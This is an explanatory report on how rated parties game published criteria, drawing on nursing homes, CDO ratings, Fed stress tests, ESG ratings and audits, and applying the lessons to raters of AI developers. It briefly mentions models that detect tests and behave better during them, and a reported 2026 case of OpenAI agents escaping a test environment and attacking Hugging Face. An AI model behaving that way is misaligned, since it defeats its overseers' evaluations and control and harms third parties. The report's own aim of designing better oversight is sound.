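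Chen and Dillender tested whether inspection ratings are informative, given how much homes prepare for inspections. Sicker patients may end up in different homes from healthier ones, so a simple comparison of death rates wouldn't answer the question. Instead, they relied on patients' tendency to go to a home nearby. Some patients live closer to a home with an above-average rating than to one with a below-average rating, and this turned out to be unrelated to the risk of death predicted from their age and illnesses.

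The analysis covers 5.6 million stays in about 15,000 homes. Staying in a higher-rated home reduced deaths within 90 days by 8 per 1,000 patients, or about 5% of the average risk. The link was stronger among homes that added fewer staff for the inspection, which suggests that gaming makes the ratings less informative but not useless. If every home tidies up before a visit, inspectors overrate all of them but can still often see which are better.

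This shows that the inspection ratings contain information, but not that they caused homes to improve. Chen and Dillender looked for improvement after 14 kinds of citation, which inspectors issue when a home breaks a standard and which can lead to fines. Some citations were followed by lasting improvement in the care they concerned. Those with vaguer criteria and smaller penalties had little effect. The comparison can't separate the effect of vague criteria from that of small penalties, but it doesn't support the idea that a rater should keep its criteria vague to avoid gaming.

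### Which of these conditions do AI ratings meet?

IIHS produces its own evidence, while CMS relied on staffing figures that the nursing homes reported themselves until it got their payroll records. The raters of AI developers are mostly in the position CMS was in before 2018, since they work from documents and survey answers that the companies write. Their position is worse in one way, because a safety framework can earn points for a promise with no number in it, whereas a nursing home had to report a staffing number that CMS could later check against payroll.

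AI safety raters have something like a crash test for released models, because anyone with access can question a model and see how it responds. The public benchmark results in the Future of Life Institute's index are evidence of this kind. But outsiders can't test how a company protects its model weights or monitors unreleased models. An equivalent of nursing homes' payroll data would be records the company keeps for other reasons, such as invoices from outside testers or logs of who used an unreleased model. Raters would need the company's permission to see these.

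AI ratings also often use tests that don't closely resemble the harm. A barrier bends a car much as a tree would, but a grade for a written policy measures something several steps away from an accident. Testing the model is closer, yet a model may detect a test and behave better during it, which would have the same effect as Volkswagen's software even if nobody at the AI company intended it. A developer can also alter a model or its instructions at any time after the test, whereas a car on the road has the same steel as the one IIHS crashed.

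The hardest condition to meet is observing outcomes. Teoh and Monfort could detect a 12% difference only because many people die in frontal crashes. With two equal groups of drivers, a study would need roughly 1,900 deaths for a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual significance level. The Future of Life Institute grades nine companies, and nobody wants the disasters that safety frameworks are meant to prevent to happen often enough for such a study. Death statistics therefore couldn't show that a criterion for catastrophic risk was useless, the way they could for a crash test.

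Smaller failures are common enough to measure. For example, a rater could count how often each company's models give dangerous instructions in ordinary use and check whether companies with better grades have fewer such cases. This would test the criteria for current harms, but it would show much less about whether a company could keep control of a far more capable model, just as the driver-side results showed little about how well cars protected the front passenger.

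## What happened when financial raters and supervisors published their methods?

Before 2008, the banks that created complex securities could design them with the credit rating agencies' software, and many securities with top grades later came close to default. The US Federal Reserve kept its bank stress-test models partly secret for fear of similar behaviour. It did not commit to inviting public comment every year on its scenarios and on major changes to the models until September 2026. The European Union now requires ESG raters, which grade companies on environmental, social and governance matters, to publish their methods. But these raters disagree so widely that raising a company's grade with one may do little for its grade with another.

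### Just enough support for a grade

A credit rating is an agency's judgement of how likely a borrower is to repay, and AAA is the top grade. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) is a company that buys a pool of loans or bonds and pays for it by selling its own securities in layers, called tranches. When borrowers in the pool default, the bottom tranche absorbs losses first, and the top tranche loses money only after all the others have lost everything.

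*The alchemy of CDO credit ratings* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) describes one example in detail, Octagon Investment Partners V, which raised $300 million in 2003 to buy mostly risky corporate loans. Lower tranches worth 21% of the deal protected the top tranche from losses, so the other 79% could be rated AAA even though the pool's average rating was only BB−. This is not improper as long as the loans don't all go bad together.

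To estimate that danger, Standard & Poor's (S&P), one of the three large agencies, simulated how many loans in a pool might default. A tranche backed by seven-year loans qualified for AAA if it could survive a default rate that the pool had at most a 0.14% chance of exceeding. For the median AAA tranche, that rate was 41%. The estimate depended heavily on how much S&P expected companies to default together, because a small change in that assumption can greatly change the probability of a very high default rate.

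S&P gave its software to the banks that arranged CDOs. Among other things, the program calculated what share of the pool an arranger could remove, or had to add, to leave "just enough" support for a given rating. For example, if a $300 million pool could lose 4% of its collateral and still be rated AAA, the arranger could remove $12 million of loans, or swap some of the safer loans for riskier ones that paid more interest, and then run the program again to check that the pool still qualified for AAA.

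Benmelech and Dlugosz studied 3,912 tranches of CDOs backed by corporate loans. By value, 70.7% of the tranches were rated AAA, while the loans behind them had an average rating of B+, four steps below the lowest investment grade. Of the 531 deals, 63% used one of four combinations of tranches. Benmelech and Dlugosz suspect that arrangers worked from a template that secured the highest rating at the lowest cost, though they call this speculation. Investors' preference for familiar deals could also explain the uniformity.

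Their figures also suggest that the top tranches did more than barely meet the requirements for their rating. In the arrangers' own simulations, the median AAA tranche survived a default rate of 49%, about 8 percentage points more than required. The median BBB tranche, in the lowest investment grade, had a margin of only 2 points.

### Fees, bad models and generous analysts

Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, followed 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. By July 2009, only 37% of the original AAA ratings were intact, and 31% had fallen to CC, a grade close to default. Among AAA tranches backed mostly by mortgage securities, 79% had lost their AAA rating, compared with 30% of those backed by corporate loans. Arrangers had the software for both types of deal, so designing deals around the formula can't be the whole explanation. The gap may have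 narrowed later, because large-scale downgrades of the tranches backed by corporate loans had begun only in April 2009.

The models themselves may have been wrong. Benmelech and Dlugosz's companion paper, *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009), blames overreliance on models that didn't allow for an economy-wide downturn, which makes many borrowers default at once. It adds that issuers used these models to build many similar CDOs, which compounded any mistake in the models. On this account, releasing the models did harm by spreading an existing error.

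Another explanation is that issuers paid the agencies and could take their business elsewhere. In December 2005, S&P updated its criteria and warned that it might downgrade tranches from 18 deals. NBER's *The Credit Rating Crisis* reports that 14 of those deals had ratings only from S&P, which suggests that their issuers had shopped around for a generous agency. But more than 80% of all tranches had ratings from at least two agencies, so such shopping probably explains only a small part of the failure.

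Fees could also influence an agency's own assumptions. In *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two departments with different financial incentives at the same agency. The department that rated new deals made more favourable assumptions than the one that monitored existing deals, and CDOs rated on more favourable assumptions were more likely to lose their ratings later.

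Analysts also departed from their own model. Griffin and Tang (2009) found that 63% of the average deal qualified for AAA under the agency's model, but about 75% received it. The adjustments were largest where the model was least favourable. In the fifth of deals with the lowest model results, 43% of the value qualified for AAA and analysts added another 27 percentage points. Deals with larger adjustments did worse afterwards. Good reasons to depart from a model, such as an experienced manager or insurance against losses, did not explain the adjustments. Griffin and Tang estimate that the AAA tranches would have received BBB on average if the agency had kept to its model and its own default standards.

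The published formula was stricter than the final ratings and predicted performance better, which is evidence against putting all the blame on the formula. Discretion can protect a rater from companies that know its rubric, but at this agency it pushed grades up. The agency was also paid for its ratings, which gave it a motive to raise them that an unpaid rater lacks.

The three explanations are compatible. Flawed models could make weak deals look safe, analysts then raised many ratings further, and the fees gave agencies a reason not to object. It is harder to establish how much harm came from publishing the models, because all three large agencies gave arrangers access to their software, so they can't be compared with a large agency that had kept its models private.

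American lawmakers responded by demanding more disclosure in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 (Zhou and Kumar, 2012, *Economic Considerations in Litigation Against Credit Rating Agencies*), and the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted detailed rules in 2014. With each rating, an agency must publish a form that gives the version of the method it used, its main assumptions and the rating's limitations. The form must also identify the five assumptions that would affect the rating most if they proved wrong. Agencies must also publish their past ratings and how often borrowers with each grade defaulted.

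Under a 2009 rule, if the final rating of a security like a CDO differs materially from the model's result, the agency must keep a record of the reason, which the regulator can inspect. None of this prevents an issuer from designing a security around the model, but it gives investors a better chance of seeing which assumptions the design relies on.

### A recession that exists only on paper

A bank stress test estimates how much a bank would lose in an imaginary recession. The United States first used one in 2009 to restore confidence in its banks, according to *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025) by Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve (Fed) governor who worked at the Treasury during that first test. The Fed now tests large banks every year. In the 2026 scenario, which it applied to 32 banks, unemployment rose to 10%, house prices fell by about 30% and commercial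 property prices fell by 39%, according to Reg Report's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026).

The Fed runs each bank's data through its own models, and the results help set how much capital (money from shareholders that can absorb losses) the bank must have. A bank can therefore gain a great deal from knowing the models. For a bank with $500 billion of assets after weighting for risk, cutting the projected fall in its capital ratio by one percentage point lowers the requirement by $5 billion, unless the requirement is already at the minimum.

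Until 2019 the Fed described its stress-test models only in broad terms. It then began to release some of the equations and to show the models' results for hypothetical loan portfolios. Leitner and Williams (2020), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, quote Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, who warned in 2016 that if the full models were public, banks could "take risks in areas not well-captured by the stress test". Suppose the Fed's model assumes 6% of car loans would go bad, and a bank knows the figure for some of its riskier borrowers is 12%. If the bank can see the model, it has a reason to lend more to those borrowers, because they pay higher interest and the test doesn't count their extra risk.

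Banks objected that they could prepare as well as possible and still fail unexpectedly. In 2024 they sued, complaining that opaque models produced volatile and sometimes unjustified results, according to Hintze (2026). Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, largely agreed. Volkova reports in *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models* that Bowman criticised the lack of "any meaningful appeals process".

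In *A regulatory stress test to-do list*, Kupiec argues that secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the Fed's stress test models are accurate. The paper uses data from the 2008 crisis to show that inaccurate models could misdirect banks' resources at great cost.

### When a secret test works

In Leitner and Williams's model, a bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. The bank knows what the risky asset would be worth in a crisis, but the regulator has only an imperfect estimate from its own model. The bank wants to buy the risky asset even when this would be bad for society. If the regulator's estimate is too low, the bank fails the test, has to sell the asset and bears a cost, such as a fall in its share price.

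If the regulator reveals its estimate, the bank buys every asset that will pass, including those it knows the regulator has overvalued. If the estimate is secret, the bank has to weigh the gain from passing against the loss from failing. An asset that is worth more is more likely to pass, so the bank's private knowledge makes it more careful with bad assets.

Suppose a bank earns $70 million if it buys an asset and passes the test, and loses $70 million if it buys the asset and fails. The bank buys if its chance of passing is above 50%. If an asset of borderline value to society has exactly a 50% chance of passing, the bank buys the assets that are good for society and avoids the bad ones.

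A bank that loses $280 million by failing the test will buy an asset only if its chance of passing is above 80%, so it turns down some assets that society would want it to buy. The regulator can correct this by making the test easier, so that a borderline asset passes 80% of the time. Leitner and Williams prove that if the regulator can set the pass mark freely, secrecy is better than full disclosure.

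Full disclosure becomes better when one pass mark has to apply to banks that differ enough. A bank that loses only $30 million by failing will buy an asset whenever the chance of passing is above 30%. Making the test easier to suit the cautious bank would encourage this one to buy even worse assets, while making it harder would lead the cautious bank to refuse more good assets.

The regulator can also reveal part of what it knows, for example by telling the bank only whether its estimate is above a certain value. Learning that the estimate is low then discourages the bank from taking the risk, while learning that it is high may encourage the bank to take too much. In the published version of the paper, Leitner and Williams (2023) find that some disclosure may be best if banks have a strong appetite for risk.

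It is unclear which case describes the Fed. The banks it tests range from huge trading firms to regional lenders, which favours disclosure. But the Fed's test now mostly adjusts how much capital each bank needs, and few banks fear failing it outright. Leitner and Williams also warn that publishing results for hypothetical portfolios could lead many banks to buy the same assets, because they can predict how the test will treat them. A single error would then hurt all those banks, as it did with CDOs.

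### A stress test that everyone could copy

The US government has published a stress test in full before. In 2001, the regulator for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two giant companies that buy and guarantee American mortgages, set out its model in a public rule. In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015), Frame, Gerardi and Willen found that the regulator never updated the model's specification or parameters while the rule was in force, and that it assumed too mild a fall in house prices. As a result, the test greatly underestimated the two companies' mortgage losses, and the government had to take control of both in September 2008.

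Frame, Gerardi and Willen show that the model stagnated, but they don't show that the companies gamed it. To change the model, the regulator would have needed a new round of rule-making, a slow process in which the tested companies can object. Disclosure rules can therefore weaken a test even if no company games it.

### The Fed opens its models

In October 2025 the Federal Reserve asked for comment on its stress-test models, its framework for designing scenarios and the scenarios for 2026 (Federal Reserve, 2025). It proposed to document the models' equations, variables, assumptions and rationales, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*. The vote on the proposal was 6 to 1.

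Barr, who cast the vote against, predicts in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025) that disclosure will make the results too optimistic, because the Fed will choose less cautious models and the banks may game them. He warns of an "ossified exercise" that gives "illusory comfort". Bloomberg Government's *Fed’s Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (2025) reports that, at a conference a month earlier, he suggested setting capital requirements separately from the test results. That would reduce the reward for gaming the test.

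The Fed published the 2026 scenarios for comment in late October 2025, about two months before the date of the balance sheets it would test. This gave banks some time to adjust their holdings. In two months, a bank can sell bonds or buy protection against a fall in share prices, but it can't rebuild its mortgage business.

In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) finalised the scenarios with few changes and froze banks' existing stress-test capital requirements until 2027, so that the next calculation could take public comments into account. Bowman said the freeze would let the Fed correct deficiencies in its models. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, calls it an example of the stagnation he had predicted, because the requirements no longer reflect the banks' current risks.

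On 30 September 2026 the Fed adopted the final rules, again by 6 to 1, as Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, reports. TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* sets out the main changes:

- The Fed will invite comment every year on the scenarios and on any material changes to the models.
- From 2028 it will average each bank's two most recent results to calculate its capital requirement.
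- It will test banks with large trading operations against two market shocks and count whichever causes the larger loss.

The last change may limit gaming, because a trading position that does well in one shock may do badly in the other. The Fed expects the rules to halve the year-to-year swings in capital requirements without materially changing the total. The total will depend partly on whether banks change what they own once they know the models. Barr opposed the final rules too, and said they would significantly weaken the test.

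Bank groups dropped their lawsuit against the Fed after it finalised its new stress-test rules (Hill, 2026, *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*). The first test under these rules is due in 2027, so there is no evidence yet on whether banks will game it.

### Six ratings of the same company

Publishing a method helps a company game a score only if investors rely on that score. Investors who use ESG ratings can choose among several that conflict. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six prominent ESG raters and found correlations between their ratings of 0.38 to 0.71, with an average of 0.54, compared with above 0.9 for credit ratings from different agencies.

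Berg and colleagues sorted the raters' indicators into common categories to find out why their ratings disagreed. Differences in what the raters measured accounted for 38% of the disagreement, for example when one rater considered lobbying and another did not. Differences in weights accounted for only 6%. The other 56% came from measuring the same thing differently. One rater might judge a company's treatment of workers by staff turnover, and another by the number of lawsuits over working conditions. Raters also tended to score a company well in many categories if they had a good opinion of it overall.

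These results suggest that publishing weights reveals little about why ESG ratings differ. To understand a grade, a reader would need to know what evidence the rater used for each topic and how it judged that evidence. AI ratings also produce diverging rankings, but the study covers different raters and companies, so its findings may not apply to them.

The disagreement affects companies as well as investors. A company can't easily tune its reports to six raters that look for different things, which offers some protection against gaming. But a company that really improves may see one grade rise and another stay the same, so it has less reason to improve.

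### What poorly rated companies did

Some companies respond to a bad rating by improving. In *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (2010), Chatterji and Toffel studied several hundred companies around the time that KLD, an early ESG rater, began to cover many more companies. Those that received poor environmental ratings then reduced their toxic emissions more than companies with better ratings or none. The response was stronger in highly regulated industries and among companies that could improve more cheaply.

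This is better evidence than a rise in the rating itself, because the rating is supposed to reduce emissions. But the companies report their own emissions to the government, so some of the reduction might be in what they reported rather than what they emitted. The study also measures the effect of receiving a rating, so it can't show how much knowing the criteria added.

*How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* (2009), an earlier study by Chatterji, Levine and Toffel, examined whether KLD's ratings predicted companies' later conduct. Companies with more environmental "concerns" in KLD's ratings later polluted slightly more and broke more rules. KLD's environmental "strengths", such as pollution prevention and recycling, predicted neither outcome.

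Since 2 July 2026, EU Regulation 2024/3005 has required ESG raters to publish their methods, models and main assumptions, along with their data sources and the limitations of those sources. A rater that combines environmental, social and governance scores into one grade must also give the weight of each. Clients and rated companies are entitled to more detail than the public. The regulation also puts raters under the supervision of the European Securities and Markets Authority.

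The regulation leaves raters free to choose their own methods, so it won't necessarily make their grades agree. It is also too recent to have had a measurable effect. Raters that already operated in the EU had until early August 2026 to tell the authority they wanted to continue, and until early November to apply for permission.

### How cheaply could they change what was rated?

The three cases differ in how much it costs the rated party to adjust the thing being rated once it knows the formula.

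| What the rater judges | Cheap to change | Expensive to change |
|---|---|---|
| A CDO | The loans in the pool and the size of each tranche, before the sale | Very little |
| A bank's balance sheet | Trading positions, hedges and new purchases | Long-term loans and whole lines of business |
| A company's ESG record | Policies, targets and reports | Factories, supply chains and most emissions |

CDOs were the easiest to adjust because an arranger could redesign one on a computer before creating it. Banks have less freedom, so any gaming of the Fed's models will probably show up first in their trading positions and new purchases. A company that wants a better ESG rating can make both easy and harder changes, and it can start with its reports.

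A published criterion can be very useful when companies can improve cheaply. In Chatterji and Toffel's study, the companies with the cheapest ways to cut pollution responded most. With CDOs, however, the cheap adjustment left the risk in place or increased it.

Like a CDO, an AI developer's safety framework is easier to adjust to published criteria than a bank's loan book is. SaferAI's checklists and weights are public, so a company could ask a language model to score a draft framework, then revise the wording and rescore it until it reached the company's target. Each attempt would take minutes, while changing how the company tests its models or decides when to release them could take months.

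## How can a rater publish its criteria and still catch gaming?

A rater can publish its criteria and still catch gaming if companies can't predict exactly what it will check, if it uses evidence they didn't write, and if the penalty for a false claim outweighs the benefit. Audits with access to internal records come closest to meeting all three conditions. The first American law to require such audits of AI developers doesn't require them until 2028.

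Keeping the rubric secret would also stop a company from redrafting its safety framework until it gets the score it wants, but secrecy hides the rater's own mistakes.

### Teachers who couldn't check their scores

From 2011 to 2015 the Houston school district judged many of its teachers partly by a formula it had never seen. The software company SAS calculated how much a teacher's students had improved on standardised tests compared with the state average, and treated its program as a trade secret. According to the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, student performance made up half of the overall appraisal for several years. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

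Teachers received a general description of the method and a list of the students linked to them, which wasn't enough to recalculate a score. An expert hired by the teachers' union saw far more of the code than any teacher could, but couldn't reproduce the scores either. The district admitted that it never verified the scores and that mistakes could occur. It said that correcting one would mean paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change every other teacher's result.

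The union sued, and in May 2017 the judge let one of its four claims proceed, the claim that teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct before they lost their jobs. He relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over a drug test and couldn't have their samples retested. He wrote that SAS could keep its secrets, but that the remedy for firing people based on a secret algorithm was to overturn the policy. This wasn't a final ruling, and Loewus (2017), in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers’ Union Over Value-Added Scores*, reports that the district settled that October.

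The judge rejected the union's claim that the system was too vague. Teachers knew that the district would judge them by their students' progress, but they couldn't check whether SAS had measured it correctly. A rater can therefore keep some things, such as the questions, secret before a test, as long as the rated party can examine the result afterwards.

The union also alleged that the scores were biased against teachers with certain types and sizes of class. The court didn't have to decide whether this was true, and an outsider could hardly find out without the formula and the data. An AI rater with secret weights would be just as hard to challenge. Suppose one developer scores 90 on outside testing and 30 on governance, and another scores the reverse. A rater that sets its weights after seeing the scores can put either company first.

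The constitutional rule in the Houston case binds public bodies, so it wouldn't apply to a private rater. But the more a government relies on a private rating, for example to decide which AI systems it buys, the stronger the case for letting companies check their scores.

### Public standards, private questions

In a held-out test, the rater publishes the standard but not the test questions. For example, it could announce that a model must refuse to help make nerve agents however the user words the request, publish its scoring rules with a few sample questions, and write 200 new questions for the test. A developer then gains little by training the model on the samples.

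The rater can also compare results on public and private questions. If a model passes 90% of 200 public questions but only 70% of 200 equally hard private ones, the developer may have tuned it to the public set, or the public questions may have entered its training data by accident. A five-point gap on tests of this length could easily be chance. Private questions also stop a model from looking up the answers. NIST, the US government's standards agency, cites a case in which models' performance fell by about 15% when an evaluator blocked a website that hosts many benchmarks.

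Experts have to write and check the new questions, which don't stay private for long because the rater has to send them to the developer's servers to test a model that runs there, and the developer can record them. The rater may as well publish each set after using it, which also lets companies dispute bad questions. However, private questions don't help against a model that recognises tests.

Some details are too dangerous to publish even afterwards. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a public checklist for how developers should report tests of their models' chemical and biological capabilities. A developer may leave out sensitive details if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes a statement from that body in its report. Developers should also report which version of the model they tested and which safeguards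 were active. A company that gave its testers a heavily restricted version would have to admit it, lose credit or lie. But STREAM assesses only the reporting, so a thorough account of a weak test could do well.

Held-out questions can test models but not most of what a company does. The closest equivalent is an unannounced drill. With the company's general consent, a rater could report a serious flaw through the company's public channel and measure how long someone competent takes to respond.

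### Random checks of a public list

If a practice takes weeks to examine, the rater can publish the whole list and check only a sample. As the ten-practice example showed, this works only if the reward is large enough given the chance of a check.

The rater should draw the sample after the companies submit their claims, so that they can't prepare only the ones it will check. It should also draw the sample in public, for example with numbers from a state lottery. Otherwise, a rater that disliked a company could choose the claims that company was least able to support.

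The main weakness of sampling is that the result depends on luck. If a company fakes two of its ten claims and the rater checks three at random, the company has a 47% chance of escaping detection. An equally dishonest competitor may be caught in the same year, so a single round is a poor basis for comparing the two. If the rater draws a new sample each year, the chance of escaping detection three years in a row is about 10%.

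### Changing the criteria

A rater can also replace some of its criteria in each edition, much as IIHS added passenger-side crash tests. A company with good practices throughout will probably meet many of the new criteria already, but one that has only revised its documents to fit the old criteria will have to start again.

Changing the criteria makes scores hard to compare over time, as happened when the Foundation Model Transparency Index revised its indicators. The rater can reduce this problem by scoring companies under both the old and new rubrics in the year of the change. Suppose a company scored 60 last year, and this year it gets 62 under the old rubric and 50 under the new one. Readers can then see that it improved slightly and that the new rubric is harder. The rater has to score each company twice that year, and it still can't tell how the company would have scored on the new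 criteria in earlier years.

Frequent changes to the criteria also discourage improvements that take years. A developer has less reason to spend two years building a team to monitor its unreleased models if the criterion may disappear before the team is ready. The rater would probably do better to keep the important practices on the list and change the evidence it asks for. It could ask for the monitoring team's records one year and interview the team the next.

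### Counting what goes wrong

A rater could count failures, such as security breaches or cases where a model escaped its test environment, instead of judging practices. A company can't lower that count by adding a paragraph to its framework, but it could still do so by noticing or reporting fewer failures, as nursing homes looked safer when they left falls out of their reports.

A developer that monitors its models closely may therefore look worse than a careless one. Larger companies also tend to have more incidents because more people use their models.

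In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it realised it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. If Hugging Face hadn't noticed, the attack might not have appeared in any count based on OpenAI's own reports.

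State law produces some incident data, but little that a rater can use. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) says that developers in California must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but that a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A loss of control that hurts nobody might therefore go unreported, unless it counts as another kind of incident, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wants the law to require monitoring for serious incidents while a model is in training or evaluation.

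The version of Illinois's law in the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* exempts incident reports from freedom-of-information requests. The state would publish only anonymous totals, so a rater couldn't tell which company had which incidents.

### A second measure that nobody is trying to raise

American states judge schools by tests that the schools have a strong incentive to prepare students for. The federal government also gives a sample of students a separate test, the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which has no consequences for individual schools. If students have learned more, scores should go up on both tests.

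In the 1990s, Kentucky rewarded schools whose scores on the state's own test rose. Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron found that gains in mathematics were roughly four times as large on that test as on the national one. Some of the gap could come from differences in what the two tests cover. Students may also try less hard on a test that doesn't count, but if they do so every year, this lowers each year's scores without hiding an improvement.

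A second measure for AI developers could be an anonymous staff survey. If a company gets a high grade for governance because its framework lets the safety team delay a release, a researcher could ask members of that team whether they believe they could do so in practice. Such a survey is cheap, but the company may discourage staff from answering or press them to answer favourably.

The second measure has to stay unimportant to the companies. If the rater adds the survey to the grade, or newspapers start to rank companies by it, managers have a reason to influence the answers. A rater could instead use the survey only to find out which of its criteria are no longer good measures of safety, and publish the results for the whole industry.

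### Letting auditors in

An auditor with internal access can read test logs, check a claim about outside testing against the testers' invoices, and talk to staff in private. They could tell apart the three companies whose system cards contained the same sentence about outside testing. The rater can publish all its criteria, because a company that has no logs isn't helped by knowing that an auditor will ask for them.

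Audits are expensive, take weeks of skilled work and expose trade secrets. Outside auditors also can't rely much on earlier internal checks. Stelling and colleagues gave a score of 0% for internal audit to seven of the twelve companies they rated.

Companies often choose and pay their own auditors, which creates the same conflict of interest as at the credit rating agencies. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution against public limits. Some factories instead had auditors assigned to them at random. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely than ordinary auditors to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited cut their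 pollution.

### How many claims does an auditor have to check?

In the earlier example, cosmetic compliance saves a developer $1.5 million on a criterion worth $5 million in reputation. If an audit always exposes the fake and takes away the reward, the developer risks $5 million to save $1.5 million, so honest compliance is more profitable once auditors check more than 30% of claims. If the developer also has to pay a $10 million penalty, it risks $15 million, and auditors need to check only a little more than 10%.

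In general, a developer gains more from honesty than from faking when a × d × (R + F) > s. Here a is the share of claims that auditors check, d the chance that an audit exposes a fake, R the reward, F the penalty and s the saving from faking.

The table uses real maximum fines as penalties. California's is $1 million per violation, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. The California State Assembly's analysis shows that lawmakers reduced it from $10 million while considering the bill. Illinois allows up to $3 million for repeat violations, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

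| Penalty on top of the lost reward | Share to check if audits expose every fake | Share to check if audits expose half |
|---|---|---|
| None | More than 30% | More than 60% |
| $1 million (California) | More than 25% | More than 50% |
| $3 million (Illinois, repeat violation) | More than 19% | More than 38% |
| $10 million (California's earlier proposal) | More than 10% | More than 20% |

Suppose a small rater covers nine developers that each claim ten practices, and each audit takes three weeks. A $10 million penalty would reduce the number of audits it needs from 28 to ten, and the time they take from 84 weeks to 30.

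These figures apply only to practices that an honest company would adopt. If a practice costs $8 million and the reward is worth $5 million, the company loses money by adopting it, so it would either fake the practice or give up the points. Faking it with a document that costs $0.5 million earns $4.5 million if nobody checks. To make faking unprofitable, auditors would have to check more than 90% of claims if there were no penalty, or more than 30% if the penalty were $10 million. Even then, the company would stop claiming the practice rather than adopt it. Outside testing that delays a release could easily be this expensive.

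Large penalties also make mistakes worse. If auditors wrongly fail one honest claim in 20, a company could lose $15 million even though it did what it claimed. The higher the penalty, the more important it is that companies can see the evidence against them and appeal.

### Who can check AI developers' claims?

Private raters can't demand a company's records, but some governments can, and the law is changing quickly.

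| Law or pledge | Who can check what | Status in November 2026 | Are the criteria public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The attorney general can sue over false statements and broken frameworks | In force since January 2026 | Yes, in the law and each company's framework |
| California SB 813 | Companies may hire verifiers that the state has approved | Signed in September, with approval criteria due by January 2028 | The criteria for verifiers will be. Verifiers propose their own methods |
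| California AB 1405 | Only registered auditors may carry out certain AI audits | Signed in September, with the registry due by January 2029 | It sets rules for auditors, not safety criteria |
| Illinois SB 315 | An independent auditor checks each large developer every year | Signed in July, with audits from January 2028 | The legal duties are, but one key term has no definition |
| EU AI Act | The AI Office can demand documents and test models | Enforcement powers since August 2026 | Yes, in the law and a code of practice |
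| Anthropic's and OpenAI's pledges | Outside evaluators would work inside the companies | Voluntary, made in September 2026 | No law sets any, so this depends on the companies and evaluators |

SB 53 penalizes false claims but doesn't provide for routine checks. The law firm Akerman points out that neither California nor New York has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework. SB 53 also exempts false statements made reasonably and in good faith, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as violating a framework.

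California has other ways to punish false claims. On 16 November 2026 it sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The complaint's caption cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The state calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive and wants the company to change its practices and give up the profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has identified.

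If California wins, a false claim could cost much more than $1 million. But the suit shows how hard it is to get evidence afterwards. The state subpoenaed OpenAI in September, and the attorney general's office says the company still hasn't answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

California's two newer laws deal with the auditors. Under SB 813, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, verifiers apply for state approval and explain which benchmarks and methods they propose to use. They later send the state and the legislature yearly summaries of their methods. Developers don't have to hire a verifier, but a company might want to, because if someone sues it over harm from its AI, a completed audit can count as evidence, though not conclusive evidence.

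An auditor who hopes to work for a company has a reason to audit it leniently. According to the state's summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the other law prohibits auditors from negotiating for a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier draft would have kept them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards.

Illinois goes furthest in requiring audits. Its auditors check whether a developer complies with the law's rules on frameworks, including the duty to follow its own framework. They also assess the developer's "internal controls", which DLA Piper says the law doesn't define. The auditor gets access to all necessary materials. The developer publishes the report but may remove trade secrets and security details, and no state body has an explicit right to see the full version. The version of the law on the Illinois General Assembly's website forbids payment that depends on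 the result, but the developer hires the auditor, the arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat.

A developer can also make the Illinois audit easier by promising less in its framework, because the audit checks whether the developer keeps its promises. A rating like SaferAI's, which takes points off for weak promises, would partly counter this.

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself or through independent experts. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million. In the example, a fine that large would make faking unprofitable even if auditors checked just 0.5% of claims. Developers can show they comply by signing the code of practice and submitting frameworks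 that meet its criteria. These criteria are public, but the evidence a company gives the AI Office may not be.

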